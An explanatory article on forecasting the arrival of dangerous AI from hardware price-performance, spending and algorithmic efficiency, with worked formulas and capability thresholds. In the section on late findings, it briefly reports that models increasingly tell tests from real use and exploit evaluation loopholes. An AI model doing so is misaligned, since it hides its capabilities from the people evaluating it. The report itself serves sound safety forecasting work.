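# How hardware trends and organisational priorities affect when dangerous AI could arrive

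## What drives the date: hardware, money and research effort

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. The timelines that matter most for safety policy concern dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Forecasters mostly look at what has improved AI systems so far and estimate how long the same causes will take to produce the ability in question.

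These estimates depend mostly on two factors. Computation keeps getting cheaper, a trend loosely called Moore's law, and organisations keep choosing to buy more of it and to pay researchers who find better ways of using it. The second factor reflects organisations' priorities, since they could have used the same money, chips and staff for something else.

### Moore's law and the price of computation

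In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until so many chips come out defective that the unit cost rises again. At any given time, then, some number of components per chip gives the lowest unit cost. Moore put that number at 50, noted that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years. According to the Computer History Museum, his trend line was based on only five data points.

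Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the causes of this growth. Chip complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore saw no reason for chip size or line width to stop improving soon, but designers had nearly run out of wasted space, and he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* still describes the law as a doubling of transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

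Moore's 1975 paper is a good model for timeline forecasting. He split a trend into factors, asked how long each could continue, and multiplied them together.

Transistor count is the wrong measure for forecasting when dangerous AI could arrive. Designers can use extra transistors for memory or additional cores, and neither necessarily makes a given program run faster. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on forecasting, notes that the speed of general-purpose processors kept pace with Moore's law until about 2005 and then fell behind. Computing performance can also grow faster than transistor counts suggest, as it did when AI researchers moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once.

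Forecasters need to know price-performance, the computing performance that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in operations per second per 2024 dollar, at a single standard level of numerical precision. Newer chips often run faster at lower precision, so a series like this misses part of the gain.

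Chips can deliver more performance per dollar even as they get more expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compares two Nvidia chips, the GB300 and the P100 from 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

### Counting computation

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. People use "compute" for both a quantity of operations and a rate, as *Transformative AI and Compute* warns, and mixing them up gives nonsense. FLOP measures how much work a job took, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works.

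Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Two laboratories with equal training compute may produce very unequal models because one has better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures this difference. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern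 wave of interest in the field. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's original rate would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

The number is less certain than it looks, because AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

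Sources use some terms differently. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "algorithmic efficiency" for the compute needed to reach a given performance, so the quantity falls as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same progress in two ways, as less compute for a fixed capability or as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. The word "algorithmic" is also slightly misleading. In Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data.

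Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. It estimates how many operations a developer would have needed to match today's model by scaling up the base year's methods without improving them. Hernandez and Brown calculated it for 2012 to 2018. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency about 25-fold, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They were unsure how well one image-recognition task represented AI as a whole, but they thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low because their method doesn't count the advances that first made a new capability possible.

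Economists can use the term "effective compute" differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it to mean the research labour that a stock of chips can supply by running trained models. Its figures are not comparable with the ones above because they concern the use of models after training.

### What organisations choose

Organisational prioritisation is the money, chips, staff and political backing that laboratories and governments give to advancing AI rather than to other ends. Nobody can measure a priority directly, but outsiders can observe four choices that reveal it.

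Total spending is the most visible of these drivers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The date also depends on the share of the world's AI chips that goes to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone accounted for 10% to 15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch's figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together is 20% to 30% for that year. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that only part of that capacity goes to their frontier laboratories. Frontier developers could therefore grow for a while by taking chips from other uses, even if chip production did not increase. This could not last long, because a group that starts with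 a quarter of the supply would have all of it after quadrupling its share.

A laboratory also has to divide its money between developing models and running them for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 came to about $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion for R&D compute (all the computing used to develop models) and about $2.7 billion for running models for customers. Training the models that are eventually released accounts for only a small part of the R&D figure. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* attributes the larger part to experimental compute, which covers trials, synthetic data and models that never reach the public. Using a company's total spending in a formula that calls for training spending will therefore overstate training spending several times over.

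Governments can also delay or hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026), which limits what laboratories elsewhere can buy. A government could also fund a crash programme. In her 2020 draft report, one of the best-known timeline models, Ajeya Cotra used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as guides and supposed that spending on one training run might reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

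### The accounting identity

These quantities fit together in one line. Effective compute equals price-performance times spending on training times algorithmic efficiency:

E = P × S × A

Here S is in dollars, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year (so A = 1 in that year), and P must be in FLOP per dollar for the units to match. Price-performance is usually given in FLOP per second per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) converts this to FLOP per dollar by multiplying by a chip's service life and by its utilisation, the fraction of peak speed it reaches in practice. With that report's assumptions of a two-year service life and 35% utilisation, a $30,000 chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second yields about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and $100 million of hardware cost buys a training run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If service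 life and utilisation stay constant, they don't affect the growth rate.

Growth rates multiply in the same way as levels. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to ten. Their investment figure is only a proxy for S because it covers computing hardware in general. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives figures closer to the terms of the identity. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. The measured growth is fivefold. This match is only a weak check, because the measurements cover different periods and analysts often estimate training costs by dividing compute by price-performance, in which case multiplying the two will roughly reproduce the compute figure.

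The identity leads directly to a date. Suppose a dangerous capability requires effective compute E*, and the best current model has E₀. The gap is G = E*/E₀. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, then after T years it has grown by g multiplied by itself T times, and the threshold arrives when that product equals G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = log G / log g

where g is the product of the yearly growth factors of P, S and A. With a 100-fold gap and tenfold yearly growth, T = 2/1, or two years.

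Because the formula uses a logarithm, a large error in the threshold shifts the date only slightly when growth is rapid. If the gap in this example is really 1,000-fold, the answer moves from two years to three, so a tenfold error shifts the date by one year. If effective compute only doubled each year, the same error would shift it by 3.3 years. When growth is not steady, the formula doesn't apply as written, and the forecaster has to multiply the yearly growth factors together until they reach G. Cotra's model worked this way because she expected hardware, spending and algorithms each to level off eventually.

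### Why the drivers move together

The identity is true by definition, but it does not follow that S can change without changing P or A.

Hardware progress partly reflects how much the industry was willing to spend on it. Hernandez and Brown quote the economists Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling chip density every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI observes that Nvidia's relatively high margins reduce the performance its customers get per dollar.

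Spending also pays for better algorithms, through salaries and experimental compute, and some methods show their full advantage only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern holds, algorithmic progress depends partly on how much compute developers can buy, and some of the gains credited to ingenuity are due to spending. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less than it takes to train a frontier model, so it is unclear how much of the effect persists at that scale.

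AI progress also increases the money, hardware and research effort that drive it. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought users, revenue and then investors, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Better AI can also do some of the research: Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. Tadepalli considers whether this feedback loop could become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up with no additional chips or staff. If so, g would rise over time, and a formula with a constant g would give dates that are too late.

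For the 100-fold gap, suppose spending contributes a factor of 2.5 to the tenfold yearly growth. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, the identity implies that growth would fall to fourfold a year and the wait would rise from two years to 3.3. But researchers with a flat budget would probably find improvements more slowly. If algorithmic growth fell from threefold to twofold a year, for example, the wait would be 4.7 years. This second slowdown, which the identity does not predict, more than doubles the delay.

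### The order of work

The forecaster first chooses a capability threshold, which is needed to measure the remaining gap. The next step is to estimate the growth of each driver: the price-performance of hardware, spending on training, gains from research, and government action that speeds these up or holds them back. Multiplying the growth rates, with their uncertainties, gives a range of dates. It makes sense to divide the credit between cheaper hardware and organisational choices only after this step, and doing so is harder than multiplying the rates because the drivers are linked. Finally, the forecaster checks the method by applying it to forecasts whose dates have already passed.

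## Choosing which capability to date

The formula for the arrival date includes the gap between today's best model and a dangerous one, but "dangerous" is too vague for anyone to measure that gap. Two forecasters could agree on every growth rate and still give dates ten years apart, because one has in mind a model that helps a novice grow a virus and the other a model that could overpower a government. The forecaster therefore has to name a testable ability and say beforehand what test result would show that a model has it.

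### Turchin's Dangerous AI

Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, tried to define the danger without defining intelligence. The journal *Futures* published his article in 2019, after reviewers had advised him to remove the dates in case they encouraged states to pursue AI. By 2021 he thought this concern no longer applied, and the revised version, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021), has a date in its title.

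He defines dangerous AI as AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. It need not be conscious or pass for human. It might be an autonomous agent that outperforms people at most tasks, a tool that speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude, or a state that combines AI with mass surveillance and a nuclear arsenal.

Turchin adds that the threshold falls over time, because causing a catastrophe is partly a computational problem that other technologies make easier. Better machines for reading and synthesising DNA, for example, reduce the skill that anyone, human or AI, needs to make a dangerous flu virus. In the accounting identity, E* shrinks while E grows. If E* halved every year while effective compute grew tenfold, a 100-fold gap would close in about a year and a half instead of two years.

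This definition is useful for deciding what to worry about, but it is hard to predict when an AI will meet it. Proving that a model speeds up weapons work a thousandfold would require building the weapon. The definition also covers dangers that would arrive at different times. Turchin himself thought that an AI able to help build weapons might be five years away, and one able to improve itself without human help about ten.

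### Planning for the 10% date

Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Turchin argues that planners need an earlier date, just as the people responsible for a bridge need to know the earliest time it might collapse rather than the average time. If safety measures are ready only on the median date, they will come too late in half of cases. He therefore asks for the date by which the probability reaches 10%, which he put before 2030, based partly on a projection of computing hardware.

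Turchin is right that people should prepare for more than the middle case, but the 10% date is hard to find. He used a survey in which the probability experts gave to human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018. He uses 10% as the cut-off in his abstract but later proposes 5% as the lowest level of risk worth acting on. In that survey, the 5% date was 2022 and the median was around 2061. The 10% date, at the same rate, would be 2026. Turchin conceded that one could dismiss the early part of the curve as noise, but he thought it more prudent to take it "at face value".

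Forecasters have no record of dangerous AI to learn from, as engineers do with bridge failures, so the early part of the distribution mostly reflects how wrong they think they might be. Suppose two forecasters agree that dangerous AI most likely needs about 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Both give a median of three years. One sees a 10% chance that 100 times or less would be enough, so she gives a 10% chance of arrival within two years. The other sees a 10% chance that ten times or less would be enough, so he gives a 10% chance of arrival within one year. The data they share can't show which of them is right.

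A 10% date is also hard to check afterwards. If the date passes and the capability hasn't arrived, that is the outcome the forecaster thought 90% likely. Planners can still use early dates, but they should also ask for the median and for the assumption about uncertainty that explains the gap between the two.

### Three kinds of testable level

AI developers publish their own levels of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023, has a High and a Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and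 biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

Levels like these come close to the harm that people care about. But their wording leaves a lot to the judgement of the company that built the model, such as how many systems count as "many".

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's capability as a number called the time horizon. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter and is a better guide for work that has to be dependable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) gives a result of this kind, finding that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about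 half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure describes the models of 2025, so it doesn't show what models released since can do.

A time horizon suits forecasting because it rises gradually, so forecasters can extend the trend. But it measures the length of tasks, not their harmfulness. Bengio and colleagues also call current abilities "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level science questions can still fail to count the objects in a picture. A long horizon in programming may therefore be a poor guide to ability in laboratory biology.

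The third option is to choose one difficult task and see whether a model finishes it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a 32-step network attack. Completing the attack is harder to dispute than reaching a capability level defined by a developer, but it only shows that the model can break into that network under those rules.

Long tasks also make progress look sudden. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes a 32-step task with probability q³². A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 52%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a forecaster should record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes.

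### From High to Critical in 2026

OpenAI's cyber findings are a rare case of a developer declaring two successive levels within one year. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this area.

That decision was precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and called it the first model that "hits 'high'", according to a Fortune (2026) article that also reports the company's doubts.

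OpenAI took the same precautionary step one level up on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical for a model called Astra. On 1 September, after delaying parts of the model's development, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

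The first Critical model therefore came 208 days (just under seven months) after the first High one, but the High rating was a precaution, while the Critical rating was a positive finding. The interval from one "cannot rule out" judgement to the next was 183 days, about six months. Nobody knows the interval between the first models that truly had High and Critical ability. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High and a later model was the first to reach it, the real interval was shorter. It could have been longer if OpenAI had underrated GPT-5.2-Codex.

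The evidence for Critical was much stronger than it had been for High. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led exercises, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

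These are serious results, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so the claim that they meet the definition relies on OpenAI's own judgement. The press coverage does not help much, because Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) draws on a briefing by the company. It confirms what OpenAI concluded, but not that the conclusion is correct.

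### Turning a level into a multiple of effective compute

To use a threshold in the formula, forecasters have to convert it into G, the multiple of current effective compute that a model would need. They usually find a score that rises with effective compute, estimate how quickly it rises, decide what score the dangerous ability requires and extrapolate the trend to that score.

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, and the horizon has been growing eightfold for every tenfold rise in effective compute. A forecaster judges that a certain attack would take a skilled person a month of work, or 160 hours. The horizon has to grow eightfold, so effective compute has to grow tenfold (G = 10), which takes one year if compute grows tenfold a year. If the attacker instead needs 80% reliability, and the model's 80% horizon is only four hours, that horizon has to grow 40-fold. If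 it also grows eightfold for every tenfold rise in effective compute, this takes about 59 times the effective compute and nearly 1.8 years.

If effective compute keeps growing at its past rate, the forecaster can skip the conversion, extrapolate the time horizon by date and get the same answer. Converting to effective compute is only useful when spending, hardware or research is likely to speed up or slow down. For instance, a forecaster who expects budgets to stop growing needs to know G.

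An older example, from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom Turchin quotes, started from prediction error. Gwern used scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's error to its compute, to estimate that human-level performance would need 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That is about 21 doublings, which he rounded up to 22. He assumed one doubling every 3.4 months, so the increase would take a little over six years and arrive in 2027. Gwern thought this "a little unlikely". Turchin objected that the training run would cost more than a trillion dollars at the prices of the time, and that falling prices would make it affordable only in the 2030s. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured, the same increase would take about nine years. None of these estimates allows for better algorithms.

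OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed prediction error as a yardstick for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by their log-perplexity. This is the average, over a body of text the model has not seen, of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI's models gained new abilities:

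| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |

Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be, and he acknowledges that the earlier ones were not obvious in advance either. So forecasters may be able to predict when a model will reach 0.7 without being able to say whether it will be dangerous in any particular way.

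On many tasks, models' scores stay close to chance over a wide range of training compute and then climb steeply. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) noted that nobody knew how to predict where the climb would begin. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate performance, a direct measurement such as prediction error, from capability, the problems a model can solve in the real world. They note that performance improves continuously while capabilities can emerge abruptly, although they think most of these jumps are actually fast but smooth improvements.

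Log-perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki himself lists among its weaknesses that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its score, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time through training after the prediction stage. Comparing laboratories is also difficult because developers divide text into tokens differently and use different test sets. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokens.

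### Late findings and unrepresentative tests

Even a well-chosen threshold gives a poor conversion if the forecaster has the wrong date for the models that have already crossed it. Developers can report a capability only after they have trained and tested a model, and they may miss it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A company may also declare, as a precaution, that its model has reached a level when it has not.

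If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it roughly triples in six months. A forecaster who learns of an ability six months late and assumes it has only just appeared will therefore overestimate the effective compute it requires by a factor of about three. At the same growth rate, effective compute would rise 3.7-fold in the 208 days between OpenAI's two cyber findings. This figure is not based on measurements of the two models, and it may well be too low, because OpenAI's prediction scores improved unusually fast in 2026.

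Test conditions matter as much as timing. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect access reserved for approved defensive work, not the default settings. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests. A forecaster should use the results with fewer restrictions to estimate when the ability first existed. Estimating when ordinary criminals could use it also requires accounting for the safeguards, which might fail on a different date.

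The gap between passing a test and causing harm is widest in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. But a model may answer hard questions about laboratory work without making a novice any better at doing it. The relevant measure is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and without it. Measuring uplift requires a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without the model.

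A randomised biology trial published in February 2026 suggests that test scores are not a direct measure of danger, because the models' high scores did not establish how much uplift they gave in practice. The trial also cannot show how much uplift later models give, since it came out before their release. Forecasters therefore need separate dates for "scores as well as an expert on a biology test" and "helps a novice succeed in the laboratory", and nobody has a reliable way to get from the first date to the second.

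### The first laboratory and everyone else

A forecaster also has to specify who must have the capability. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of access to AI capabilities, in which better hardware and algorithms steadily lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

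Cheaper training has two effects in Pilz and colleagues' model. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a fixed level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, which also helps those who were already ahead. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the large investor gets there first, then the company and finally the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the large investor has a better model.

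The accounting identity gives the length of these delays. Suppose price-performance rises 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that a dollar buys 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. If budgets stay constant, a company with $10 million reaches any given level about three years after a laboratory with $1 billion, and someone with $10,000 reaches it about seven and a half years after the laboratory.

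Those delays could turn out longer or shorter than estimated. Leading laboratories continue to raise their budgets and now keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. But if a developer publishes its model's parameters, or a spy steals them, others gain the ability at once without paying for the training. Pilz and colleagues see the period before an ability spreads as a chance to prepare, for instance by using the leading models to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

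Biology may also be an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders reach dangerous capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Pilz and colleagues think that similar specialised tools could play a large part in developing biological weapons. A forecast based only on the largest training runs could miss this danger.

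For abilities that need large training runs, the date of first arrival depends on all three terms of the identity, including how fast the leading laboratories raise their spending. When a group with a fixed budget can train its own version depends only on how fast algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper.

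## Measuring how fast hardware gets cheaper

Analysts disagree about how fast price-performance improves, even though it looks like the easiest term of the accounting identity to measure because chip makers publish how fast their products run. Studying much the same chips, they report that a dollar buys between about 30% and 50% more computing each year. Most of that spread comes from choices they make before they fit a trend.

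### Five choices and a fitted line

The analyst has to choose the chips, the number format, the price, the inflation adjustment and the period.

A trend estimated from a catalogue of every chip on the market gives a rarely used chip as much weight as a best-seller. An average weighted by sales avoids this, but it also changes when buyers switch between existing chips. Nvidia designed its H20 mainly for export under American restrictions, and in Epoch AI's data it offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so strong H20 sales lower the average. Restricting the sample to the fastest chips also changes the estimated rate. In an older Epoch AI analysis, price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for top GPUs and every 2.30 years for a wider set of chips.

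Chips store each number in a fixed count of bits (binary digits), usually 32, 16, 8 or 4. Halving the bits makes each number less exact but usually doubles the speed of arithmetic. Comparing all chips at one number format misses the gain from switching formats. If each chip is instead compared at its fastest format, the result overstates the gain, because a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI's latest estimate multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip's score stays the same if its speed only doubles when the bits halve.

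Chip prices are hard to find because Nvidia typically announces no official retail price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Emanuele Del Sozzo and three colleagues at MIT, excludes about a third of its chips from the per-dollar analysis for this reason. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for themselves, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners as the price. That makes Google's TPU v6e look about 2.5 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside buyer would probably have had to pay Google a margin too.

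Purchase prices also leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data notes about its own series. Electricity for the chip itself adds little to the cost. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 1,100 watts, so running it constantly for a year would cost about $770 at an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, while chips of this class sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A forecaster who wants the cost of a whole data centre needs separate figures for cooling and infrastructure.

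Price cuts and inflation can raise a chip's performance per dollar even when the chip itself does not change. Epoch AI puts the price of the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. In constant dollars, its performance per dollar rose by a quarter over that time. The price cut accounts for a gain of about 15% and general inflation for about 8%.

The analyst then fits an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), where Y is performance per dollar, t is time in years and α is the value of Y at t = 0. Taking natural logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary regression can estimate. Yearly growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2/β years. For example, a slope of 0.40 means growth of 49% a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years.

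### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers 24 chips. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend in performance per dollar rises 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or 45% without the inflation adjustment.

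Hardly any single year was close to that average. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew only 6% a year, because most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and price-performance began to double every year. By the last quarter of 2025, almost 80% of spending went to Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extended the 6% trend in mid-2024 would have expected the next doubling to take about 12 years.

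The estimated rate depends on the method, even with the same data. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, which is only 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because performance per dollar was unusually high in the first quarter. Nearly a third of spending in that quarter went to a group of chips that includes several of Google's, at Google's low procurement prices, and that share shrank as H100 sales grew rapidly.

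Epoch AI calculated its confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the 12 quarters. This captures the scatter around the line, but the data contain only one large generational jump, and resampling can't show whether the next one will come late or be smaller. A forecaster should therefore use a range at least as wide as 36% to 66% for the next few years.

If the wait is short, even that range has little effect on the date. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and hardware contributes a factor of 1.49 of that. A 100-fold gap would close about two months sooner with hardware growth at the top of the range than at the bottom. The hardware rate matters much more if budgets stop growing or the wait lasts decades.

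### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 with the GB300 gives a check over a longer period. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Compounded over the nine years from 2016 to 2025, that is a 1.49-fold gain each year.

The match with the three-year estimate is reassuring, but a comparison of two chips depends entirely on the chips and on how the analyst counts their operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the speeds needed to test this. The P100 performs about 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B300, which belongs to the same Blackwell Ultra family as the GB300, performs about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. At 16 bits it should manage about half its 8-bit speed. With Epoch AI's price ratio, these figures give three different growth rates:

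| How the analyst counts operations | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations on both chips | about 118-fold | about 22-fold | 1.41 |
| Operations multiplied by bits (Epoch AI) | about 200-fold | about 37-fold | 1.49 |
| Fastest format on each chip, ignoring bits | about 740-fold | about 134-fold | 1.72 |

Epoch AI's measure doesn't fully remove the effect of shorter formats. The B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, where the usual ratio is two. Multiplying speed by the number of bits therefore still gives the chip a score more than 50% higher for 4-bit arithmetic than for 8-bit. A laboratory that trains its models in 8-bit arithmetic does not get that gain.

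The accounting identity counts FLOP the same way in every number format, so P should reflect the format in which a laboratory trains. While laboratories are switching to formats with fewer bits, FLOP per dollar grows faster than the 16-bit trend. When they stop switching, growth slows to the trend rate. Forecasters who count the switch as both cheaper hardware and a better algorithm would count it twice.

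### Why other estimates differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year and release prices grew 15%, so performance per dollar grew 41%. They didn't adjust for inflation, and doing so at a typical rate of 2.5% a year would raise that figure to about 44%. The speed of each year's fastest chip grew 69% a year, but its price grew 23%, so its performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly than that of the whole range.

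*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures entire machines instead, including the cost of the processors and network switches around the AI chips. It covers the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating, from 2019 to early 2025. Performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, faster than the 1.38-fold for AI chips in general, because the owners of leading machines buy leading chips. Performance per dollar grew only 1.36-fold a year at 16-bit precision, or 1.51-fold using the fastest number format available on each machine.

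| Source | What it measures | Growth in performance per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | all tracked sales, 2023–2025, adjusted for bits and inflation | 49% |
| Epoch AI | the same, without the inflation adjustment | 45% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 41% |
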